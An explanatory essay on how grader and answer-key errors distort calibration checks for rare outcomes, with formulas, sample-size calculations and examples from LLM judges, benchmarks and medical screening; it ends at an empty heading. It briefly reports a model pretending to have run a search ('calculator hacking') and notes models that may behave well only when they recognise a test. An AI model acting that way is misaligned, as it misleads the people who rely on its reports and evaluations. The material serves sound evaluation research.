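# How Grader Error Limits the Measurement of Calibration on Rare Catastrophic Outcomes

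## Calibration, graders and rare outcomes

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the forecast events happen. A weather service is calibrated at 80% if rain falls on about 80 of every 100 days for which it gave an 80% chance. Checking calibration requires a record of what happened, and when the event is rare, the mistakes in the record can outnumber the events. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10 of 10,000 conversations, and a reviewer labels each conversation as dangerous or harmless and is wrong 2% of the time. The reviewer will mark about 200 of the 9,990 harmless conversations as dangerous, so the record will contain roughly 210 cases, of which about 10 are real.

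Suppose one forecaster had said 0.1% for every conversation, which is exactly right. Because the recorded rate is 2.1%, this forecaster appears to have understated the danger by a factor of 21. Another forecaster who said 2% appears nearly perfect, despite having overstated the danger by a factor of 20.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A footnote compares detecting such messages to testing for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, where even a very accurate test can produce more false positives than true ones. OpenAI adds that at such low rates, small changes in how the messages are measured can substantially change the reported figures.

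A forecast (*f*) is a probability stated before anyone knows the outcome. The grader is whatever determines the recorded outcome, which may be an answer key, a human annotator, the person or program that settles a forecasting question, or a language model acting as judge. The grader's verdict on an item is its label, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The false alarm rate (*a*) is the share of non-events labeled 1, and the miss rate (*m*) is the share of real events labeled 0. Medical papers usually give the complements, specificity (1 − *a*) and sensitivity (1 − *m*). The true rate (*p*) is how often the event happens, and the recorded rate (*q*) is the share of labels that are 1.

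In the chatbot example both error rates were 2%, but the misses hardly mattered because 2% of 10 events is a fifth of one event. Even a reviewer who overlooked half of the dangerous conversations and raised no false alarms would record 5 instead of 10, an error of a factor of two. False alarms distort the count more because the grader has far more non-events to get wrong. Overall accuracy is a bad guide here, since a reviewer who marked every conversation harmless without reading any would be 99.9% accurate.

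### Reading a calibration table

A calibration table groups items that received the same or similar forecasts and lists each group's forecast beside the fraction of its items labeled 1. The numbers below are invented.

| Forecast | Items | Labels of 1 | Recorded frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 210 | 2.1% |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 503 | 50.3% |
| 70% | 1,000 | 550 | 55% |

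For a calibrated forecaster, the first and last columns should roughly agree, as they do in the 50% row. In the 70% row, the recorded frequency is well below the forecast, so the forecaster seems overconfident. In the 0.1% and 20% rows, the recorded frequency is higher than the forecast, which suggests underconfidence. Researchers often plot these figures as a reliability diagram, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the frequency on the vertical axis. Points below the diagonal are usually read as overconfidence and points above it as underconfidence, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

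A common single-number summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by group size. For this table the ECE is about 3 percentage points, more than half of which comes from the 0.1% row. The ECE is poorly suited to rare events because it measures gaps in percentage points. A forecaster who says 0.1% when the truth is 1% has understated the danger tenfold but adds less than one point to the average. For rare outcomes, it is better to look directly at the rows with low forecasts and to compare ratios as well as differences.

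Calibration is only part of what makes a forecast good. A forecaster who always says 70%, about events that happen 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell one case from another. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, reflect both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart.

### Bad forecasts, too few items, wrong labels

Three rows of the table look wrong, and each has a different cause.

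The 70% row shows bad forecasting, because the forecast events happened only about 55% of the time. With 1,000 items, chance would rarely move the observed frequency more than about 3 points from 70%, and a grader with a 2% error rate in both directions would shift it by less than one point.

The 20% row has too few items. Ten items with a true 20% chance each will produce four or more events about one time in eight, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster will often have a row like this. The same problem appears in real data. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) took daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016 and drew the diagram with 9, 10 and then 11 equal groups. The three diagrams looked drastically different, with a sharp spike where a group held few forecasts. They recommend adding consistency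 bands, an idea they credit to Bröcker and Smith, to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster would stray from the diagonal by luck alone. The ECE doesn't avoid the problem, because when forecasts can take any value between 0 and 1, no method can reliably estimate it from a finite sample without further assumptions. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) trace this to mathematical limits that hold even if every label is correct.

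Rare events make the shortage much worse. If the true rate is one in 1,000, 10,000 correctly labelled items will usually contain about 4 to 16 events. Smaller samples may contain none, and finding none is weak evidence that the rate is lower. When a sample contains no events, a standard rule of thumb called the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at 3 divided by the number of items. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations with a mental-health chatbot, uses this rule to estimate an upper limit on how often the safeguards failed to offer crisis resources across all conversations. Clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations, so the limit is 3 divided by 600, or one in 200, and a sample of that size cannot establish a lower one.

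The 0.1% row is the chatbot example again. The gap there comes from wrong labels, since chance cannot explain 210 recorded events when only 10 occurred, and the forecasts are right by construction. With a million conversations, there would be about 1,000 real cases and about 20,000 false alarms, so the recorded rate would still be 2.1%, which is 21 times too high. The margin of sampling error would shrink from about 0.3 percentage points to about 0.03. More data reduces sampling error but doesn't correct bad forecasts or wrong labels, though it does make the resulting gaps easier to see.

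Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, note that a surplus of positive medical or crowdsourced labels can mean either that the forecasts were too low or that the annotators lean towards "yes". A larger evaluation sample generally leaves this bias in place. Averaging several annotators or taking a majority vote doesn't generally remove it either, although a majority vote can reduce it a great deal under favourable conditions. Suppose three reviewers read each of 10,000 conversations, 10 of which are real cases, and each reviewer has an independent 2% error rate. The majority is then wrong about 0.12% of the time, which still produces about 12 false alarms against the 10 real cases. Human or machine reviewers who misjudge the same confusing conversations will do worse.

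Wrong labels can also worsen the forecaster's own calibration. Hanada and Futami adjusted the probabilities of a model that sorts photographs into animals and vehicles to match labels from human annotators. The model's calibration improved when measured against the annotators' labels but got worse when measured against the dataset's reference labels.

Of the three causes, only the shortage of items is visible in the table, since the number of items in a row is enough to calculate how much chance could have affected its result. Telling bad forecasts from wrong labels requires information from outside the table about how often the grader errs. The usual source is an audit, a careful second grading of a sample of items.

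### Who grades judgments about AI risk

The problem arises for three kinds of judgment about AI, which have very different graders: a model's stated confidence in its own answers, an estimate of how often a system behaves harmfully, and a forecast of a real-world catastrophe.

When a model states its confidence in an answer, the event being predicted is that the answer is correct, and the grader is usually an answer key plus some means of comparing answers with it. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for a benchmark of 2,500 hard academic questions, is a typical example. Each model gives an answer and a confidence. Nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed the questions and answers, and a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, decides whether each response matches the key. A label can therefore be wrong because the expert was wrong or because o3-mini misjudged the match. So far, the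 models' miscalibration has been large enough to detect despite these errors. The top-scoring model answers 54.8% of questions correctly and has a root-mean-square calibration error of 39 points, a measure that gives large gaps extra weight. A grader that is wrong a few percent of the time could not produce a calibration error that large.

Label accuracy will matter more as models improve, because the rare event is then a wrong answer given with near-certainty, and the distortion appears at the top of the confidence scale. If a model gives answers with 99.9% confidence and is right 99.9% of the time, a grader with 2% error would record it as right 97.9% of the time, and a well-calibrated model would look overconfident. Scale Labs already expects leading models to reach a "noise ceiling" on the original questions, and points researchers to a continually corrected version. Sanz-Guerrero and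 von der Wense looked at recent public reports for nine model families and found that none gave calibration results, although most benchmarks already supply the two inputs required, a confidence and a judgment of correctness. Their call to start reporting calibration is reasonable for middling confidences, but near 0 or 1 the judgments of correctness need checking first.

Language models increasingly grade other models for harmful behaviour, because people can't read all the traffic by hand. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts a model's misbehaviour before releasing it. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the bad replies in each of 20 categories. After release, it repeats the count on real traffic. GPT-5 graders label all the replies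 both times.

The rates are tiny. In one category, "calculator hacking", the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the count after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the miss mainly to differences between the simulated and the real environment, and there is no particular reason to blame the grader. The simulated count includes any false alarms, so they cannot have exceeded 1.7 per 100,000 simulated replies, which is mildly reassuring. But the count doesn't show how many of the recorded cases were real. Because the same grader is used before and after release, a close match between forecast and outcome would show that the team can predict what its grader will record. If the grader raised the same false alarms both times, the two numbers would agree and both would be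 wrong. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the reported rates come from a measuring procedure that may be imperfect.

Sampling error limits this method too. For example, if a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

A question resolver grades a forecast about the world by deciding, after the deadline, whether the event happened as the question defined it. On forecasting platforms, humans have mostly done this work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models with internet access instead. Three agents voted on each of 1,499 questions about politics, economics and other current affairs, and a fourth stepped in when they disagreed. A human expert then independently resolved 100 of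 the questions. From four discrepancies, the team estimated an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. That rate is low enough for comparing forecasters on ordinary questions, of which about 29% resolved "yes", but far too high for testing a forecast of 0.1%. The number of questions is also a constraint, because each one yields a single yes or no. If all 1,499 had concerned independent one-in-a-thousand events, only one or two would have been expected to happen.

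Most forecasts of AI catastrophe have no label yet. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests). When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the next batch resolves in 2030. Accuracy on those 38 showed no significant correlation with participants' views on long-term risk, so the existing labels do little to show whose catastrophe forecasts to believe. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute has since asked a panel how likely it is that a catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population, and how likely it is that AI will directly cause one on that scale. A resolver could hardly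 mistake whether so many people had died, but might find it much harder to determine whether AI had directly caused the deaths.

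## Working out the smallest probability the labels can test

### The recorded rate

The recorded rate *q* depends on the true rate *p* and on the grader's false alarm rate *a* and miss rate *m*. The formula comes from counting what a grader does with *N* items. Of these, *pN* are real events, and the grader catches a share 1 − *m* of them, so (1 − *m*)*pN* real events enter the record. The other (1 − *p*)*N* items are non-events, and the grader labels a share *a* of them as events, which adds *a*(1 − *p*)*N* false ones. Dividing the total by *N* gives

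*q* = (1 − *m*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*)

and collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

*q* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *m*)*p*.

The recorded rate *q* rises linearly with the event's true rate, from *a* if the event never happens to 1 − *m* if it always happens, so the slope is 1 − *a* − *m*.

Epidemiologists have long used this formula for imperfect medical tests. They call *q* the apparent prevalence and *p* the true prevalence (Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie, 2022, *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to language models that grade other models.

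In the chatbot example, *p* = 0.001 and *a* = *m* = 0.02, so *q* = 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.001 = 0.02096, or about 2.1%. Real events contribute 0.00098 of *q* and false alarms contribute 0.01998, so about 95% of the recorded events are grader mistakes.

### Where mistakes outnumber events

Real events and false alarms contribute equally to the record when (1 − *m*)*p* = *a*(1 − *p*), which happens at

*p* = *a* / (1 − *m* + *a*).

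This is the measurement floor. For a grader who misses few events, it is close to the false alarm rate *a*, so recorded events are mostly mistakes once the true rate drops below about *a*. Misses raise the floor, but not by much unless they are very common. With *a* at 2%, a grader who misses half of all real events has a floor of 3.8% instead of 2%.

The table gives the recorded rate for several combinations and, in brackets, the share of recorded events that are mistakes. The miss rate is 2% throughout.

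| True rate | *a* = 2% | *a* = 0.1% | *a* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6% (16%) | 9.89% (1%) | 9.81% (0.1%) |
| 1% | 2.96% (67%) | 1.08% (9%) | 0.99% (1%) |
| 0.1% | 2.10% (95%) | 0.198% (50%) | 0.108% (9%) |
| 0.01% | 2.01% (99.5%) | 0.110% (91%) | 0.0198% (51%) |

In the first column of results, the true rate falls tenfold between the last two rows and the recorded rate barely moves.

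Medical testing had this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* examined 61 antibody tests. For 49 of them, accuracy was so uncertain that, if 1% of people had antibodies, more than half of the positive results could have been false.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 model judges at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or a mishandled safety crisis. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, or about 52,000 verdicts, the judges originally raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were real failures. The team then required several runs of the same judge to agree before raising some kinds of flag, chose a suitable model for each judge, and rewrote many of the instructions so that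 only clear failures counted. The new version raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real.

These counts imply that the false alarm rate fell from about 7.6% to a little under 0.1%. Confirmed failures made up about 0.08% of verdicts, which is almost exactly at the judges' floor, and about half of the judges' flags were real, as the formula predicts. But some of the improvement came from narrowing the definition of failure, which changes the event being measured as well as the grader.

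The error rates have to come from the same kind of items as the record. For example, national health surveys ask women about symptoms of obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury that causes constant leakage of urine or feces, to estimate how common it is. In *Validation of an obstetric fistula screening questionnaire*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2022) compared answers to the standard survey question with clinical examinations of 367 Rwandan women. Answers to the question identified every urinary fistula but had a false alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a survey would report about 50 cases per 1,000 women even if none had a fistula, yet surveys in 18 African countries had reported only 1 to 40.

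According to the formula, that combination is impossible, because a question with a 5% false alarm rate should record about 50 cases per 1,000 even where nobody has a fistula. The surveys probably had a lower false alarm rate than the study. By design, more than half of the study's fistula-free comparison group had ordinary urinary incontinence, which is easy to confuse with a fistula. A recorded rate well below the supposed false alarm rate therefore suggests that *a* was measured on the wrong population. The floor is still a problem for this condition. An earlier screening study in Nepal found 2 women with urinary fistulas and 65 false positives.

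### Why false alarms matter at one end and misses at the other

Rearranging the formula gives the relative error in the recorded rate:

(*q* − *p*) / *p* = *a*/*p* − (*a* + *m*).

The term *a*/*p* grows without limit as the event gets rarer. The miss rate appears only in the second term, where it subtracts a fixed fraction. A grader that misses 10% of events leaves the same fraction out of the record whether the true rate is one in ten or one in a million.

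Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) works through how false alarms distort a low rate more than misses do. At a true rate of 0.1%, a grader with a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10% overstates the rate by 90%. If the miss rate rises to 50%, the grader still overstates the rate by 50%. The team therefore writes its grading instructions to minimize false alarms, subject to a limit on misses, and treats a sudden rise in the recorded rate as suspect until someone has checked it.

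The two kinds of error cancel when *p* = *a*/(*a* + *m*). The record overstates the true rate when *p* is below that value and understates it when *p* is above. *Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence* simulates a test that looks for 20 subtypes of an infection at once, with a false alarm rate of 0.25% and a miss rate of 20%. For this test, the errors cancel at a prevalence of about 1.2%. Most of the subtypes were rarer than that, so the test overstated their prevalence. Where the errors cancel, the total is right, but the record still includes false alarms and omits real cases, so it would mislead anyone using it to find the actual cases.

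Near a probability of 1 the roles swap. The rare outcome is now the non-event, and the formula for it is the same with *a* and *m* exchanged:

1 − *q* = *m* + (1 − *a* − *m*)(1 − *p*).

Misses now add a fixed amount to the count of non-events, while false alarms remove only a fraction of it. The measurement ceiling is 1 − *m*/(1 − *a* + *m*), or roughly 1 − *m*. If a grader with both error rates at 2% grades the model that is right 99.9% of the time, about 95% of the answers it marks wrong are actually right.

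A grader can be suitable for testing low probabilities but not high ones. Suppose a program marking exam answers accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers (*a* = 0.1%) but rejects 5% of right ones because of unusual phrasing. Its floor is about 0.1%, and its ceiling is about 95%. It would work reasonably well for testing whether a model's 1% guesses are right 1% of the time, but badly for checking answers given with 99% confidence.

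### What wrong labels do to a calibration check

In a calibration check, the formula applies separately to each group of forecasts. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a probability of *f*, the event happens with frequency *f*, and the expected recorded frequency is *a* + (1 − *a* − *m*)*f*. If both error rates are 2%, forecasts of 0.1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99.9% produce expected recorded frequencies of 2.1%, 11.6%, 50%, 88.4% and 97.9%. On a reliability diagram, these points form a straight line that is flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right.

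This makes the forecaster look overconfident at both ends, although the forecasts are exactly right. A forecast of 0.1% is also 99.9% confidence that the event won't happen, so a recorded frequency of 2.1% suggests too much certainty, even though the gap on the left is conventionally called underconfidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) includes a false gap of |*a* − (*a* + *m*)*f*| in each group. With both error rates at 2%, the gap is 2 percentage points for forecasts of 0% and 100%, and zero for forecasts of 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1 would get an ECE of about 1 point, and one who forecasts only rare events would get about 2. Errors in the labels can also make the worse forecaster score better. In the chatbot example, the forecaster who correctly said 0.1% has a recorded gap of 2.0 points, while the one who said 2% has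 a recorded gap of 0.1.

Recalibrating a model on wrong labels can turn the false gap into a real one, as happened with the animal and vehicle photographs. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, replaced 20% of the labels in medical image collections with randomly chosen wrong ones. One model was right on about 66% of chest X-rays. Under the many-category version of the formula, its recorded accuracy would be about 53%, so it would look badly overconfident. Penso then applied temperature scaling, a standard method that adjusts all of a model's confidences with a single number. Scaling with correct labels reduced the calibration error from 1.9 points to 1.5. Scaling with the corrupted labels raised the error, measured against correct labels, to 11.9 points, close to the 12 or 13 points the formula predicts.

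All of this assumes that, among items with the same true outcome, the chance of a wrong label does not vary with the forecast. Hanada and Futami make the same assumption in their method for correcting the ECE. If the grader tends to make the same mistakes as the forecaster, the distortion can reverse and hide real overconfidence.

Suppose a model states 99% confidence in a set of answers and is right on 90% of them. A grader that mislabels 2% of answers, independently of the model's errors, would record 88.4% accuracy, and the overconfidence would be obvious. Now suppose the grader is another language model that learned the same misconceptions, and it accepts every right answer and 87% of the wrong ones. The recorded accuracy is 90% + 0.87 × 10% = 98.7%, and the model looks almost perfectly calibrated.

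There is some evidence that errors can overlap enough to produce an acceptance rate of 87%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one grading model got 84 items wrong with high confidence, and a separate panel of three language models gave the same wrong verdict on 73 of them (87%). The overlap between a forecaster and its grader could well be smaller, because this comparison is between graders and covers only high-confidence errors. Still, it suggests that using three models instead of one is a weak safeguard against shared mistakes.

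The same thing can happen with rare events. If harmful replies occur 1% of the time, a forecaster says 0.1%, and a grader with the same blind spot misses nine in ten of them, the recorded rate will match the forecast exactly (assuming no false alarms). The calibration table wouldn't reveal this, but an audit could if the auditors don't see the forecasts and they estimate the grader's error rates separately for high and low forecasts.

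### How many items a test needs

An analyst who knows *a* exactly can still test for a rate below the measurement floor. This takes a much larger sample, because the analyst must determine whether the recorded rate is slightly above what false alarms alone would produce.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a failure happens once in 1,000 conversations or once in 10,000. Under a common planning standard, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting the higher rate if it is the true one (80% power), and a 5% two-sided risk of a false result if the lower rate is true. With correct labels, about 4,300 conversations are enough. They would contain 4.3 failures on average at the higher rate and 0.43 at the lower one, so the developer can conclude that the higher rate applies if three or more occur.

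When some labels are wrong, the developer has to compare recorded rates instead. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this for model judges by using the formula to convert the limit on the true failure rate into a recorded rate. If *a* = *m* = 0.02, a true rate of 0.1% becomes a recorded rate of 2.096%, and a true rate of 0.01% becomes 2.010%. The developer must then distinguish two recorded rates that are both about 2% and differ by less than 0.09 percentage points.

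When the expected counts are large, the number of items needed is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × *q*(1 − *q*) / [(1 − *a* − *m*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the two true rates. The 7.85 is the square of 2.8, which is 1.96 standard errors for the 5% risk plus 0.84 for the 80% power. In this case the answer is about 210,000 conversations, nearly 50 times as many as with correct labels. A sample of that size would contain about 4,400 recorded failures at the higher rate and 4,220 at the lower one. The difference of about 180 is 2.8 times the standard deviation of the count, which is 64.

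Cutting the grader's false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% reduces the number of conversations needed from 210,000 to about 13,500. Comparing two systems with each other takes more conversations than comparing one system with a fixed rate, because both recorded rates are uncertain. With a 2% false alarm rate, it would take about 420,000 conversations from each system.

These numbers hold only if the developer knows *a* and *m* exactly, which in practice nobody does. Suppose the developer knows only that *a* is 2%, give or take 0.1 percentage points. A true rate of 0.01% with *a* at 2.00% produces a recorded rate of 2.01%, and so does a true rate of 0.1% with *a* at 1.91%. The developer can't tell these two cases apart from the recorded rate, however many conversations are graded.

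The smallest probability that the labels can test therefore depends more on the uncertainty in the false alarm rate *a* than on the rate itself. If the plausible values of *a* span a range of width *w*, true rates that differ by less than about *w*/(1 − *a* − *m*) can produce the same record. The bound that Hanada and Futami prove for their corrected ECE similarly has separate terms for grouping the forecasts, for sampling and for errors in the estimated error rates. A larger evaluation sample does not by itself shrink the last term.

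The developer could measure *a* more precisely, but the audit would have to be very large. Estimating a 2% false alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes a careful second grading of about 75,000 non-events, and that still isn't enough here. Separating the two true rates with the planned reliability would take more than 200,000 non-events, even with an unlimited supply of ordinary labels. Carefully grading 4,300 conversations would have answered the original question directly, without the first grader. A very large audit only makes sense if known non-events are easy to obtain, for example because the developer can write harmless conversations in bulk, but the grader may make fewer mistakes on these than on real conversations.

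The false alarm rate can also change over time. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model that judged factual accuracy, and the share of responses that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a single day. Rohlfs and colleagues confirmed that the responses had not changed. Even a shift of 0.1 percentage points would ruin the test above, and it would go unnoticed.

### Upper bounds and the rule of three

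An upper limit on the true rate is easier to get than an estimate. The simplest case is a sample with no events, where the rule of three applies. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent items contain no events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. The limit is therefore about 3/*n*, so getting a limit of one in a million requires about three million items with no events.

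The approximation is good for samples of more than about 30. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) applies it to a grader instead of a forecast. Human reviewers checked 25 cases in which a model judge seemed to have raised a false alarm and found that none were real false alarms. In most of them, the judge had flagged a different, real error. The approximation gives an upper limit of 12% on the share of such cases that are real false alarms, and the exact calculation gives 11.3%.

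The rule gives only an upper limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to bound how often a model produces harmful output, and notes that the lower limit is zero whenever the sample contains no harmful output. (The interval is two-sided, so its upper limit is slightly higher than the rule's, at about 3.7/*n*.) Treating the upper limit as a best guess can overstate the probability. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in trials, and warns that this can make some of them seem more common than they are.

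A small sample can easily miss a rare event, which limits what a clean result can establish. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states this limit as a theorem about red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Below a minimum harm rate, observing no harm is not informative evidence of safety. That minimum depends partly on how many attempts the testers can make. Like the rule of three, the theorem assumes that attempts are roughly independent. This assumption fails if a model recognizes the test and behaves well throughout it, and more attempts of the same kind don't help.

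The rule of three can be adjusted for wrong labels using only the grader's miss rate, *m*. Real events that the grader catches contribute (1 − *m*)*p* to the recorded rate, *q*, and false alarms can only add to that, so *q* is never less than (1 − *m*)*p*. Dividing an upper limit on *q* by 1 − *m* therefore gives an upper limit on *p*. If a grader records no events in *n* items, the upper limit on *p* is 3/[(1 − *m*)*n*]. A 2% miss rate barely raises this above 3/*n*, and a 50% miss rate doubles it to 6/*n*. Using this limit requires some evidence that the grader catches events when they happen, because a grader that never flags anything would also record none. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly recommends asking, when a medical trial reports no side effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

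A grader with a 2% false alarm rate would flag about 60 of 3,000 harmless conversations, so it will almost never return zero flags. One solution is to have careful reviewers check every flag. If they reject all 60, the count is zero, and the limit holds as long as *m* includes real events that the reviewers wrongly reject.

Even without that check, the record puts an upper limit on the true rate. With 210 events recorded in the original 10,000 conversations, the recorded rate, allowing for chance, is below about 2.34% with 95% confidence. Dividing by 0.98 puts the true rate below about 2.4%, whatever the false alarm rate. This limit is 24 times the true rate of 0.1%, so it can't test a forecast of 0.1%, but it would rule out a forecast of 5%. If an audit also showed that *a* is at least 1.9%, solving the formula for *p* would reduce the upper limit to about 0.45%. The lower limit would stay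 at zero unless the audit could also show that false alarms are too rare to explain all 210 recorded events.

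## Finding how often a benchmark's answer key is wrong

Suppose a model answers 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, stating 99.9% confidence each time. If 3% of the entries in the answer key are wrong, grading against it will count about 30 of those correct answers as mistakes, and the model's measured accuracy will be about 97%. Its stated confidence implied about one mistake in 1,000, so anyone who trusts the key will conclude that the model is badly overconfident.

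The event in this example is a correct answer. A wrong entry in the key always causes a correct answer to be marked wrong, so the miss rate *m* is 3%. The false alarm rate *a* is lower, because a wrong answer gets credit only if it matches a wrong entry. On a test with four options, a model that picks at random among the three wrong options matches a wrong entry a third of the time, so *a* is 1%. When the answers are numbers or short phrases, *a* is usually close to zero. Either way, the measurement ceiling is about 97%, well below the model's stated probability of 99.9%.

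A model that has learned the key's mistakes, perhaps because the benchmark was in its training data, could give 30 wrong answers and still get a perfect score.

Auditors look for wrong entries in three main ways. They have people check labels that an algorithm flags as suspicious, ask experts to redo the labels from scratch, or review only the questions that strong models seem to get wrong.

### Flagging suspicious labels

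*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied the first approach to ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. For each item, a model that had not trained on it estimated the probability of every possible label. An algorithm used these probabilities to estimate how often the labelers had confused one class with another, and so roughly how many labels were wrong. It then flagged that many items, starting with those where the model most strongly preferred a different label. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item (or a sample, for the two largest datasets), and the team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers confirmed it.

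On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. Confirmed errors averaged 3.3% of each collection, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the team examined only the validation set of 50,000. The algorithm flagged 5,440 labels, and the workers rejected 2,916 of those, or 5.8% of the validation set.

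All of these figures are lower bounds, because nobody had looked at the unflagged items. When experts reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet photographs, one chosen at random from each class, they found problems with 16%. About 89% of the photographs were unflagged, so this raised the estimate for the whole set by 14 percentage points, from 6% to about 20%.

The same calculation works for any audit that begins with flags:

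error rate = (share flagged × error rate among the flagged) + (share unflagged × error rate in a random sample of the unflagged).

The second term can be larger even if the flags are informative. A flagged ImageNet label was 2.6 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, but there were eight times as many unflagged labels. If an auditor checks a random sample of 300 unflagged labels and finds no errors, then by the rule of three the error rate among all unflagged labels could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no errors.

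More than half of the faulty unflagged photographs behind the 20% figure had a correct label, but a second label also applied, for example because the picture showed two objects. A model that names the second object loses the point, so these photographs count as grading errors in a calibration check, but they are a different problem from a wrong answer key. Only 3.2% of the unflagged photographs had a single label that was clearly better than the given one.

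Flagging is particularly unreliable for rare labels. Algorithms of this kind flag labels in which the model has little confidence, and models tend to have little confidence in classes they have seldom seen. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, illustrate this with a small artificial dataset in which one class makes up 10% of the items. They mislabeled five items in each class, and the ten items that the algorithm rated least reliable were all in the rare class. After they calibrated the underlying model, the algorithm flagged items from both classes. In a record of rare harmful events, an uncalibrated algorithm would probably flag many labels of 1 whether or not they were wrong. This does little harm if people check the flags, but automatically deleting the flagged items could remove most of the real events.

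A flagging algorithm also can't find mistakes that its model shares. Northcutt and colleagues found signs that stronger models share more of them. They ranked 34 models on the mislabeled ImageNet photographs for which people had agreed on a better label. NASNet fell from first by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Some of this reordering may be an artifact of how the photographs were chosen. They were flagged because the predictions of a close relative of ResNet-18 differed from their labels, which probably gave similar models an advantage.

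### Asking experts to redo the labels

Full re-annotation avoids the problem of unflagged errors but takes much more work. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 chosen at random from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that was then a standard measure of language models. The experts traced questions to their original source where they could. They checked whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the key gave that option.

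"Are We Done with MMLU?" reports faults in more than 9% of the questions sampled, but estimates a rate of 6.49% for the whole of MMLU. The rates differ because the sample gave every subject equal weight, although subjects vary in size. Virology was the worst subject, where 57% of the sampled questions were faulty and the answer key was wrong for about three in ten. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all the virology questions and 93% on those without faults. A version of that model with perfectly calibrated confidence would have looked very overconfident on virology because of the faults in the test.

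Experts who recheck an answer key also make mistakes. Gema and colleagues had three annotators check the same questions in five error-prone subjects and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for whether a question was faulty was 1.0 in formal logic but only 0.64 in human sexuality and 0.67 in virology. A later team rechecked 100 of the high-school mathematics questions and agreed with the re-annotation on 99 of them. In the other case, an expert had changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

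One bad correction in 100 is weak evidence for any particular error rate, but it shows that the floor problem also applies to audits. If a key is wrong 1% of the time and the auditors wrongly reject 1% of good entries, about half of the errors they report will actually be correct entries.

Experts can also easily overlook some faults. Many of MMLU's law questions assume US law without saying so, and an American lawyer may not notice.

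### Reviewing what strong models get wrong

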